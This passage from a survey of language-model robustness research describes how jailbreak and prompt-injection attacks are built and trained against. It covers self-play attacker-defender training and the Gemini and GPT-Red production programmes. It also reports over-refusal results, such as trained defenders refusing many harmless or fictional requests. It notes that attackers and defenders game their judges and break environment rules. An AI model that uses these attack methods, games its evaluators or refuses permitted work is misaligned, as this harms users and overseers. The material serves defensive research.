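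The objective's effect also depends on the model being trained. A cosine is never greater than 1, but the distance in the second term grows with the length of the internal states, which Ma and colleagues measured at about 10 for Llama and 182 for Qwen. A change of 1% of a state's length is therefore a distance of 0.1 on Llama and 1.82 on Qwen. With the original settings, the second term dominated on Qwen and the harmful states didn't move. Ma and colleagues corrected this before obtaining the 27.4% result.

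### Attack and defence compute as models grow

Making models larger may not resolve these difficulties by itself. Howe and colleagues tested how robustness changes with size in families of open models, first in *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024). Larger models gained much more from adversarial training than smaller ones, but without it, size improved robustness little or not at all.

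Later versions of the study, the last titled *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared the compute used by attackers and defenders. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given robustness, but each example took so much more compute to process that the total went up. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, both for models that had undergone adversarial training and for those that had not. For every model in the study, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did from extra adversarial training, but the trend with model size left open the possibility that defenders would gain the advantage with much larger models.

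As an example of such a disadvantage, suppose the compute an attacker needs grows as the square root of the defender's training compute. A defender who uses four times as much compute then only doubles the amount the attacker needs. But the comparison also depends on how often each side must use that compute. A developer trains once for all users, whereas a search attacker must search again for every request. A learned attacker reuses its training, so this difference puts it at less of a disadvantage.

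### Training models to reason first

The methods so far act on a model that starts its answer immediately. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, and developers can train those steps to deal with safety. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI taught models the text of the company's safety rules and how to apply them:

1. A reasoning model answers prompts with the relevant rules in front of it, and its reasoning refers to them.
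2. A judge model that also has the rules keeps only the good examples.
3. The model trains on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so it has to learn to recall them.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards final answers that follow the rules. The judge doesn't see the reasoning at this stage, because rewarding it directly could teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

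OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and reported that they resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests. Both can improve together if the model gets better at telling jailbreaks from harmless requests, but not if it only refuses more often.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) changed what OpenAI's training rewards. A model that must either comply or refuse has to guess the user's intent, which is hard for questions about biology or computer security that have both good and bad uses. Safe completion scores the output instead:

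reward = helpfulness × safety

A detailed but dangerous answer gets no reward, because its safety score is zero. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details can score well on both safety and helpfulness, and so earn more than a bare refusal. OpenAI used this training in GPT-5 and found that it made the model more helpful and its remaining safety failures less severe. Less severe failures limit what a learned attacker can gain from a successful disguise. However, someone could try to assemble a dangerous answer from several permissible ones.

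Developers can also make a reasoning model more robust after training by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. Across many kinds of attack, the success rate fell as the models reasoned for longer, in many cases towards zero.

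More reasoning helped least where the rules were ambiguous. When a task has a clear right answer, such as a sum, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to notice an attacker's interference. For some harmful requests, though, the attacker could find a version that the policy didn't clearly forbid, and more reasoning can't resolve that ambiguity. The study also found attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Some got the model to reason less than usual, and others drew it into long, unproductive reasoning that didn't protect it. An operator therefore can't treat the length of a model's reasoning as a measure of its safety.

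### Spreading the safety signal over the whole reply

Two methods from late 2026 train the reasoning with reinforcement learning but differ in where they apply the safety signal. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²* that a single safety score for a whole reply can reward a model for a correct refusal even if its reasoning missed the danger or spelled out harmful details. They instead use four scores, with GPT-4o judging whether the reasoning identifies the risk, whether the whole reply is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful.

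Training begins with 100 worked examples of safety reasoning. The method then discards prompts the model already handles and favours those of medium difficulty. Reinforcement learning mixes safety prompts with mathematics and programming problems, and a correction keeps the two from pulling against each other. If g_s is the update that would improve safety and g_r the one that would improve general reasoning, the corrected safety update is

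g_s − [ min(0, g_s · g_r) ÷ ‖g_r‖² ] × g_r

The formula leaves g_s unchanged unless it conflicts with g_r, in which case it removes the conflicting part. For example, if g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 1), the corrected update is (3, 0).

The table compares results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The middle column shows results for the same kind of reinforcement learning with a single safety score.

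| Measure | Original | One score | Four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to WildJailbreak attacks | 53.2% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Safe replies to PAIR attacks | 48.6% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Reasoning that recognises the risk | 24.6% | 27.3% | 77.9% |
| Programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench) | 39.8% | 34.9% | 33.7% |
| Average on general tests | 65.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% |

One score made most final answers safe but barely improved the reasoning, while the four scores improved both. On DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the share of reasoning that recognised the risk rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

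Sun and colleagues say their correction effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability that safety training causes. Their proof covers only the first-order effect of each update and leaves an error that can build up over many steps. After training with the correction, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about ten fewer of the 166 programming problems than before, and only about two more than a version trained without the correction.

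The effect on harmless requests is more serious. The 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 47.7% of harmless prompts across three tests designed to provoke over-refusal, compared with 4.7% before training. Adding harmless examples that look dangerous to the training data reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the share of safe replies to WildJailbreak attacks from 98.4% to 95.6%. The main safety figures in the table match the version with the 47.7% refusal rate.

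Sun and colleagues measured depth with the per-token comparison that Qi and colleagues had introduced. The trained model differed from its base throughout its replies to harmful prompts, but hardly at all on general ones. This shows that training changed late tokens. It does not show that the model would recover from a harmful beginning, because new phrasing in the safety reasoning would also raise the divergence.

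### Putting the signal in an early decision

Ma and colleagues accept that the start of a reply largely determines the rest, and try to make use of it. At every turn, their defender writes one line about what the user really wants and one line with its decision, COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then replies. The training conversations come from known harmful or harmless starting points, so a simple rule can check the final decision without a judge:

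reward = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, otherwise 0

The second condition prevents the model from collecting the reward by writing REFUSE and stopping. Each turn also has a length limit, because the model padded its early replies until it ran out of room for the dangerous last one. A second version of the training uses a judge to score the reply and allows a third decision, SAFE-REDIRECT. The rule can't handle that option because refusing and redirecting are both acceptable responses to a harmful request.

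The table gives the share of safe replies across five multi-turn benchmarks, the share on human-written jailbreaks alone, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused.

| Model and training | Safe, average | Safe, human-written | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama, instructions only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama, trained with the rule | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
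| Llama, trained with a judge | 92.9% | 71.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, instructions only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, trained with the rule | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen, trained with a judge | 87.6% | 63.1% | 16.8% |

On Llama, training added far more protection than telling the model to follow the format, but at least a quarter of the human-written jailbreaks still worked in every version. On a second test of over-refusal, both models trained with the rule refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

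Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision to see whether it controls the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models safe in every case. Forcing COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models were still far safer, so training had changed the replies as well as the decisions. Protection after the decision is limited, however. When they forced REFUSE and then supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, safety fell as the text got longer. Llama stayed fairly safe when the text was short, but training made only a marginal difference on Qwen.

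### The two designs compared

Each study removed parts of its method to find out which mattered most, and the most important part differed. For SAVeR², it was the score for harmful content. Removing it cut safe replies to WildJailbreak attacks from 98.4% to 66.4%. For ShallowDefend, it was the explicit decision. Without it, the Llama model did worse on human-written jailbreaks than with no defence, even though a judge was still scoring its replies for harm. The attacks may explain part of the difference. WildJailbreak puts the whole disguised request in one prompt, while a multi-turn attack makes each message look like a natural continuation of the last, and a model that has to make an explicit decision may be less likely to go along with it.

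An operator can read the early decision with a simple program, block the reply if the decision is REFUSE, and hide that line from the user so that an attacker can't train on it. The decision's training signal is also hard to corrupt, whereas GPT-4o's scores in SAVeR² agreed with human labels 90% to 94% of the time. But the rule makes the model choose between answering and refusing in every conversation, which safe completion was meant to avoid.

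An attacker who persuades a ShallowDefend model that a request is harmless has got past its main safeguard. SAVeR² also trains the model to keep harmful content out of everything it writes after that first judgement, so a mistaken judgement should matter less, though this advantage disappears if the answer is disguised too. It is unknown which design would take a learned attacker more effort to break. Sun and colleagues tested their design with standard attacks such as GCG, PAIR and TAP. Ma and colleagues replayed scripted conversations in both training and testing, so the user's next message did not depend on the defender's last reply. They list attackers who adapt as an open problem.

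## Training experiments in which attacker and defender learn together

One way to prepare a defender for adaptive attackers is to train it alongside one, so that it faces new attacks as they appear. Liu and colleagues did this with Self-RedTeam, first released in 2025, in which one model plays both attacker and defender in the zero-sum game that their equilibrium theorem describes. Several later designs use Self-RedTeam as a baseline.

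### One round of Self-RedTeam

1. The program draws a seed request from a pool of 26,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. Half of the seeds go straight to the defender, and the rest go to the attacker first.
2. In the attacker role, the model reasons privately and then rewrites the seed. A harmful seed should become a disguised request with the same aim. A harmless one should end up looking suspicious while staying harmless.
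3. In the defender role, the same model sees only the prompt. It reasons privately again and then replies.
4. WildGuard, a safeguard classifier with 7 billion parameters, acts as the judge. It labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
5. These labels determine the rewards. The defender gains from safe replies, from refusing harmful prompts and from answering harmless ones, and the attacker's game reward is the opposite. A separate term rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's intent.
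6. The program computes advantages separately for the two roles, because their rewards pull in opposite directions, and then updates the shared weights on both.

The next round starts with the updated model in both roles. In the main version, the model also trains on ordinary conversations with replies written by the original model. On a general helpfulness test, the 14-billion-parameter model won 38% of comparisons with this extra training and 21% without it. The extra training also made the model less safe, raising the success rate of disguised requests in the WildJailbreak dataset from 27.2% to 37.2%.

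Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They report cutting attack success by up to 95%, which matches the result for plainly worded harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. WildJailbreak's disguised requests succeeded 67.5% of the time against the same model before training and 21.4% after. Attacks that adapt to the defender's replies were harder to stop. On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%. X-Teaming, in which language models plan and carry out a whole conversation, succeeded on 88% of requests before training and 80% after.

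### What a moving opponent adds

To see whether the defender's progress affects the attacker, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse than that attacker's, measured by how much they differed in meaning. When GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 tactics, the attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacks. A fixed defender stays vulnerable to any tactic that works, so training doesn't push the attacker to find others.

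More varied attacks don't necessarily produce a better defender. The table compares reinforcement learning on fixed prompts with self-play, and both include the extra conversation training. Each cell gives the attack success rate after training on fixed prompts, then after self-play.

| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, prepared attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 19.3% / 17.8% |
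| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 8.4% / 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% |

Self-play helped all four models on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. It made little difference on HarmBench, where two of the models did slightly worse. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, not counting the conversation training.

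### Paying the defender to help

A reward for safety alone gives full marks to a defender that refuses everything. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, score their defender in almost the same way as Self-RedTeam does, with 1 point at stake for harm and half a point for refusing or answering correctly:

| Request and reply | Harm score | Refusal score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
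| Harmful, harmful answer | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless, refused | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, answered | +1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |

Suppose half of the requests are harmful. A defender that refuses everything averages 1.0 with or without the refusal score. A defender that answers every harmless request but also gives a harmful answer to 10% of the harmful ones averages 0.9 on the harm score alone, so training would favour refusing everything. With the refusal score included, the second defender averages 1.35, so training would favour it instead.

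The useful defender's advantage shrinks as the attacker improves, and once more than a third of harmful requests succeed, refusing everything scores higher again. A strong attacker early in training can therefore push the defender to refuse too much, even with this reward.

The values also favour blunt refusals. A reply that responds to a harmful request with safe information earns 0.5 if the judge doesn't count it as a refusal, while a bare refusal earns 1.5. The deflection reward that Paulus and colleagues use avoids this. *Learning to Attack and Defend* discourages vague answers to harmless requests by multiplying a relevance score by a detail score. A reply rated 9 out of 10 for relevance and 2 out of 10 for detail earns only 0.18.

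The kind of harmless requests the defender practises on also matters. Wen and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 7B only on plainly worded harmful requests. This version answered 99.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but only 49.6% of those in WildJailbreak, which are written to resemble jailbreaks. Self-RedTeam guards against this by having the attacker disguise harmless seeds too.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of Self-RedTeam with the latent adversarial training of Sheshadri and colleagues shows that a model with a low attack success rate can also fail to answer most harmless prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, prepared HarmBench attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time after latent adversarial training and 13.8% after Self-RedTeam. But the model given latent adversarial training answered only one of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, while the Self-RedTeam model answered 94.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues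 had found almost no over-refusal on their own test, with a slightly older Llama model.

Private reasoning can reduce over-refusal, but not in every model. Llama 3.1 8B answered 85.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts when Liu and colleagues trained it with private reasoning, and 52.8% when they trained it without. But when Wen and colleagues required the defender to reason in a set format, Qwen2.5 7B answered only 70.0% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 94.5% otherwise. They therefore require the format only of the attacker.

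### Later designs

MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Wen and colleagues argue that one set of weights can't serve both roles well because their training signals conflict. MAGIC first trains the attacker on example attacks, since a safety-trained model often refuses to write any. The two models then take turns training for 15 updates while the other stays frozen. Wen and colleagues define the equilibrium separately for each prompt, so their theorem covers every sampled reply and not just the average, but it applies only if training reaches that equilibrium.

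Paulus and colleagues, who swap the rewards for harmful and harmless requests, also use separate models, but they update both at every step. Their judge compares two replies and picks the better one, whereas the judges in the other designs score each reply on its own.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* uses a curriculum in which the attacker first trains alone on single messages, then against a defender that is also learning. In this second stage, training switches between the two every ten updates. Other attackers go on to train on multi-turn conversations, but the paper reports only defenders trained against single-message attacks.

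The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B before and after each kind of training. The first two columns are attack success rates, and the last two show how many harmless requests the model answered. The figures for *Learning to Attack and Defend* come from training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
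| Self-RedTeam | 27.8% → 16.1% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 94.0% → 94.5% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 82.4% → 81.2% | 100% → 94.4% |
| *Learning to Attack and Defend* | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

All four rows start from the same model, but its HarmBench attack success rate before training ranges from 18.8% to 36.3% because the studies used different judges and settings. This makes the rows hard to compare. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its defenders answer more of XSTest's harmless prompts than Paulus and colleagues' defender. But the 81.2% it gives for that defender comes from Paulus and colleagues' paper, where the model answered only 82.4% before training. Each method lowered the share of harmless prompts answered by at most two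 percentage points from its own starting point.

Results on other models were more mixed. Paulus and colleagues' training cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%. DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a set of well-known human-written jailbreaks, still succeeded 42.0% of the time, down from 49.3%. MAGIC reduced the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Qwen2.5 14B answered from 93.6% to 88.8%.

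In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker and defender in longer cycles. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the defender on the attacks that worked. The attacker started without any example jailbreaks. They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on, using the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one cycle and to 0.115 after three.

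To test whether the learned attacks mattered, Markasserithodi and colleagues ran the same defender training on attacks collected from PAIR. This gave strong protection against PAIR but little against most of the other attacks. On one benchmark, it cut PAIR's score by 87% but the score of TAP, a similar method, by only 9%. The average reduction across all five kinds of attack was 28.6%, compared with 43.2% after training on the learned attacks.

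After the first cycle, the CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, the figure reported in the paper's abstract. However, it answered only 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, and 8% of those that ask about harmless acts in settings such as games and fiction. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues justify the refusals by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction or role play. But a defender that refuses fiction has learned to recognise a style of request, and an attacker can switch to another style.

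How much the attacker needs to keep learning is less clear. When Paulus and colleagues kept their attacker from improving, attack success barely changed on HarmBench (from 4.7% to 5.1%) but roughly doubled on WildJailbreak, from 8.5% to 16.6%. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a learning attacker instead made the defender somewhat less safe but more useful. Full MAGIC had 19.8% attack success on WildJailbreak, compared with 12.7% when the attacker was frozen, but its defender answered 94.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 81.2%.

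### When one side always wins

If both models start from scratch, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Almost every attack then fails, which leaves both models with little to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* measured the effect by removing the attacker's head start. The average attack success rate on WildJailbreak against the trained defender rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. There were only three runs of each kind, and the runs without the head start varied widely (standard deviation 16.9 points).

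*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains a guard model to protect a frozen target and ran into the same problem. It compares attackers in matched pairs, but untrained attackers succeeded so rarely that both in a pair scored zero and training stalled. Once the attacker had been trained on known tactics, 41% of its rewrites succeeded during training. The guard eventually cut attack success from 36.0% to 4.6%. This result depends on what the guard detects, so it isn't comparable with results for retrained models.

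The defender can also get too little training signal. Markasserithodi and colleagues found that their defender refused nearly every plain harmful request and complied with nearly every disguised one, so its replies to any one prompt mostly earned similar scores. Reinforcement learning still raised the refusal rate on disguised requests from 0% to 48%. They then sampled many replies from this partly trained model, kept the best refusals, and trained the model to imitate them. When it produced no refusals for a prompt, another model wrote one.

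### An attacker with one trick

Attackers often settle on a single approach even when others would work. Suppose an attacker uses approach A 90% of the time, with 80% success, and approach B 10% of the time, with 70% success. Its average success rate is 79%. A is slightly above that average and B is well below it, so training makes B rarer, even though B usually works, until the defender sees only A.

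*Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that an attacker trained against GPT-4.1 used the same kind of framing in nearly all its sampled attacks. Rewarding less predictable wording made the text more varied but cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the underlying strategy hardly changed. Another method, which balanced the predictability of individual tokens, made almost no difference. Both methods act on word choice, and an attacker can word the same strategy in many ways.

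This narrowness may explain why DAN jailbreaks still succeeded 24.0% of the time against the paper's best defender, even though its attack success rate on HarmBench was only 4.7%. The proposed remedies are to reward the attacker for strategies it hasn't used recently and to add jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training, but the paper tests neither. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a defender that keeps adapting helps because overused attacks stop earning reward.

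### Gaming the judge

Both players can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Paulus and colleagues saw signs of this when they replaced their pairwise judge with one that scored each reply separately. Rewards looked better during training, but the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender rose from 8.5% to 30.8%. They conclude that scores for individual replies are easier to exploit than pairwise comparisons, though a better scoring judge might narrow the gap. Simple rules can block the crudest tricks. *Learning to Attack and Defend* gives the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such answers could confuse the judge.

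MAGIC's results raise a similar concern. Wen and colleagues used the safeguard classifier Qwen3Guard both to train the defender and to produce most of their safety figures, but used GPT-4o as the judge in one set of tests. On undisguised HarmBench requests, the original Qwen2.5 7B gave harmful replies 25.0% of the time according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6% according to GPT-4o. After training, the figures were 1.9% and 13.4%. Other settings may have differed between the tests, but the gap suggests that part of the gain was specific to the judge used in training. The rest is a real improvement, since GPT-4o's figure also fell by nearly half.

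To check whether the gains came from exploiting one classifier, Liu and colleagues trained a version with Qwen3Guard and tested it with WildGuard. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 27.8% to 14.2%, slightly better than the 16.1% for the version trained with WildGuard. This makes that explanation unlikely, although judges from different developers can still share blind spots.

### Forgetting old attacks

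A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may lose its resistance to earlier ones. Self-RedTeam reduces this risk for plain requests because half of its seed prompts always reach the defender unchanged. Paulus and colleagues generate prompts and replies with a running average of each model's weights, so neither side trains only against its opponent's latest changes. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 8.5% with this averaging and 49.5% without it. They attribute the difference to more stable training and did not test for forgetting separately.

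Wen and colleagues paired attackers and defenders saved at different stages of training and tested every combination on 320 HarmBench requests. A late defender losing to an early attacker would be a sign of forgetting. They report that the attacker improved at first but then had more difficulty getting through as the defender adapted. They interpret this as the game settling into an equilibrium. Because all of these attackers came from the same line of training, the test can't detect weaknesses that none of them found. A broader remedy is to train the defender against a population of attackers. Liu and colleagues cite work that does this for prompt injection, but Self-RedTeam's defender trains against only the current attacker.

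### Tests with a fresh attacker

None of these jailbreak studies reports a full test with a new attacker trained against the finished, frozen defender. Without such a test, a low attack success rate may mean only that the original attacker got stuck on one approach.

Liu and colleagues used PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming, which respond to the defender but don't update an attacker's weights. Paulus and colleagues later tested their own trained attacker on the Self-RedTeam version of Qwen2.5 7B. With ten tries per request, it succeeded on 40.9% of HarmBench requests, compared with 55.6% on the original model. That attacker had trained against a different defender, so one trained against the Self-RedTeam model would probably do better.

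The same attacker succeeded on only 11.3% of requests against Paulus and colleagues' own defender, but that defender had trained with it. The results for PAIR (7.2%) and TAP (10.0%) are better evidence of the defender's robustness because neither attacker was used in training. MAGIC's defender did worse against outside attacks. TAP succeeded on 35.6% of requests and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a store of strategies as it runs, on 54.7%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports only fixed-benchmark results for its defenders, so it doesn't show how they would fare against an attacker that adapts.

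The same paper shows that training can make an attacker much stronger. Qwen2.5 14B, given attack instructions but no training, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 33.0% of HarmBench requests with a single message. After 200 training steps it succeeded on 79.5%, and a version trained for multi-turn conversations reached 91.0%. A defender that resists an untrained attacker such as PAIR may therefore still fail against a trained one. Testing against a trained attacker is also practical, since the training ran on one machine with four GPUs, apart from calls to GPT-4.1.

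CHASE comes closest to the missing test because its second and third cycles begin by training the attacker further against the hardened defender. Over the three cycles, the attacker avoided refusal on 51%, 62% and then 76% of requests, but the replies became less specific and less convincing, and its average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. On JailbreakBench, one of the two benchmarks, the score fell only from 0.311 to 0.306 in the last cycle. Each later attacker continued from the previous one, so it may have inherited the same blind spots. Markasserithodi and colleagues did not train another attacker against the third cycle's defender, which has the study's best results.

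## Adversarial training of production models

The self-play studies trained open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also used automated attacks to train the models behind their products, with far more data and computing power. Both companies concentrated on prompt injection, so judging how far this training protects against jailbreaks requires separate evidence.

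### Training Gemini on attacks found by search

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind runs automated attacks against each version of its Gemini models and trains later versions on the attacks that worked. In their main scenario, an AI agent reads an email or calendar entry that contains text from an attacker. The conversation also contains private data, such as a passport number, and the attack succeeds if the model calls a function that sends this data to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the data or the conversation in advance, so a single planted text x has to work across many of them. The attacker therefore tries to maximise

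E[ A(M(u, d, x), d) ]

where u is the user's side of the conversation, d is the private data and M(u, d, x) is the model's output. A is 1 if the output contains the right function call with the data in it, and 0 otherwise.

The researchers used three search attacks, none of which updated the attacking model's weights. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70% of test conversations in every scenario. They then built training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

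1. They generated varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and handles private data.
2. They ran the attacks and kept the planted texts that worked. Another model used these as examples to write thousands more.
3. To get correct replies, they ran the model with an added warning not to expose private information. They kept the replies that ignored the planted text and did what the user had asked.

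Gemini 2.5 learned from these examples by demonstration and also went through reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the third step. The researchers then reran the attacks from scratch on the new model. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites the text, sees only the output) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
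| Actor-Critic (rewrites the text, sees probabilities) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search (appends random tokens, sees probabilities) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points. Adversarial training nearly eliminated the attack that uses random tokens, but TAP still worked almost every time on the tool missing from the training data. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably limited the gains against attacks in ordinary language. They found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

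A static test would have missed most of the remaining weakness. On 1,799 prompts optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. Adding a warning after the untrusted text reduced TAP's success rate on the calendar to 6.2%. The same warning had already limited it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of that protection comes from the warning. The warning also has a drawback, because users sometimes want an agent to share private data with someone they trust.

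### What GPT-Red can change and see

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a learned attacker that OpenAI built to find prompt injections and to supply training data for its production models. GPT-Red can change one tool response in an agent's task or a small set of files, for example by replacing one search result or editing a market report that the agent has downloaded. It can't change privileged files, such as the user's standing instructions to the agent.

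GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that it will replace. It can also try attacks on the defender a limited number of times before submitting one. After a try, it sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and often the token probabilities as well. Wallace and colleagues call this black-box access, but it gives an attacker much more information than a public chat window does. This helps in training a defender, because better-informed attackers find harder attacks.

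An attacker trained with reinforcement learning will also break the rules to win if it can. For example, it might rewrite how the search tool works when it should control only the contents of one web page. Programs and model judges therefore check each attack for things like its length and whether it matches the format the tool normally returns, and an attack that breaks the rules gets no reward. Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective after a qualitative review, but they give no error rate.

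OpenAI built most of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, including web research, email and calendar work, function calls, coding, and operating a computer through screenshots. A program interrupts the task at a chosen point and lets the attacker edit one part of what the defender is about to read. OpenAI can therefore turn new kinds of training task into attack scenarios without much extra work.

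### One round of GPT-Red's training

1. The program picks a task and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking simulated private data or deleting files.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. It submits a final version when it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. The program checks that the attack follows the rules.
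5. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place. The earlier tries don't count.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The fifth step favours reliable attacks. A defender samples its replies, so an attack that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries but will probably fail in the run that counts. The defender's reward for finishing the task discourages over-refusal, because an agent that stopped work whenever it read something suspicious would lose that reward.

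The tries in the third step let GPT-Red search within each session as well as learn between sessions. Wallace and colleagues found that, with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over several tries worked better than making the same number of independent attempts, particularly when there were more tries.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5-series production model. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use the attacking skills it learned.

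### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies, as also happened in smaller self-play experiments. Adding more defenders changes which strategies work best. Suppose one trick succeeds 80% of the time against one defender and 5% of the time against eight others. An attacker that always uses it would average about 13%. If each of the other defenders has its own weakness, an attacker that first probes its opponent and then picks a suitable trick could get close to 80% against all nine.

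Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often depended on the defender, so those that worked on one did not always work on another. The attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in the specific model it was attacking. GPT-Red's full training run used a varied set of defenders, including OpenAI's most robust earlier models up to GPT-5.5.

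This also makes GPT-Red a better test of new models. An attacker that has memorised one trick is of little use once developers have trained against it, but one that has learned how to probe can try something else.

### Frozen and trained attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller controlled experiment to see what the attacker's learning contributes. It used direct injections, which are chat messages meant to override higher-priority instructions. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model instructed to attack, a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender and revise them, and a model that learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. Small-scale studies had found a less consistent benefit from letting the attacker learn.

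During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose and fell repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. The attacker used simple overrides first and more elaborate attacks later. Wallace and colleagues also tested saved attackers against saved defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, old and new, so the attacker was not just forgetting one skill as it learned the next. When only the attacker trained, it became good against its own opponent but did worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat one strategy.

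Training also made GPT-Red a stronger attacker than the model it started from. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, it did about as well as an untrained GPT-5.5 on the easy tasks but kept making progress on the hard ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for human contestants. Part of that gap comes from being able to query the defender, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without queries and much better with them. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

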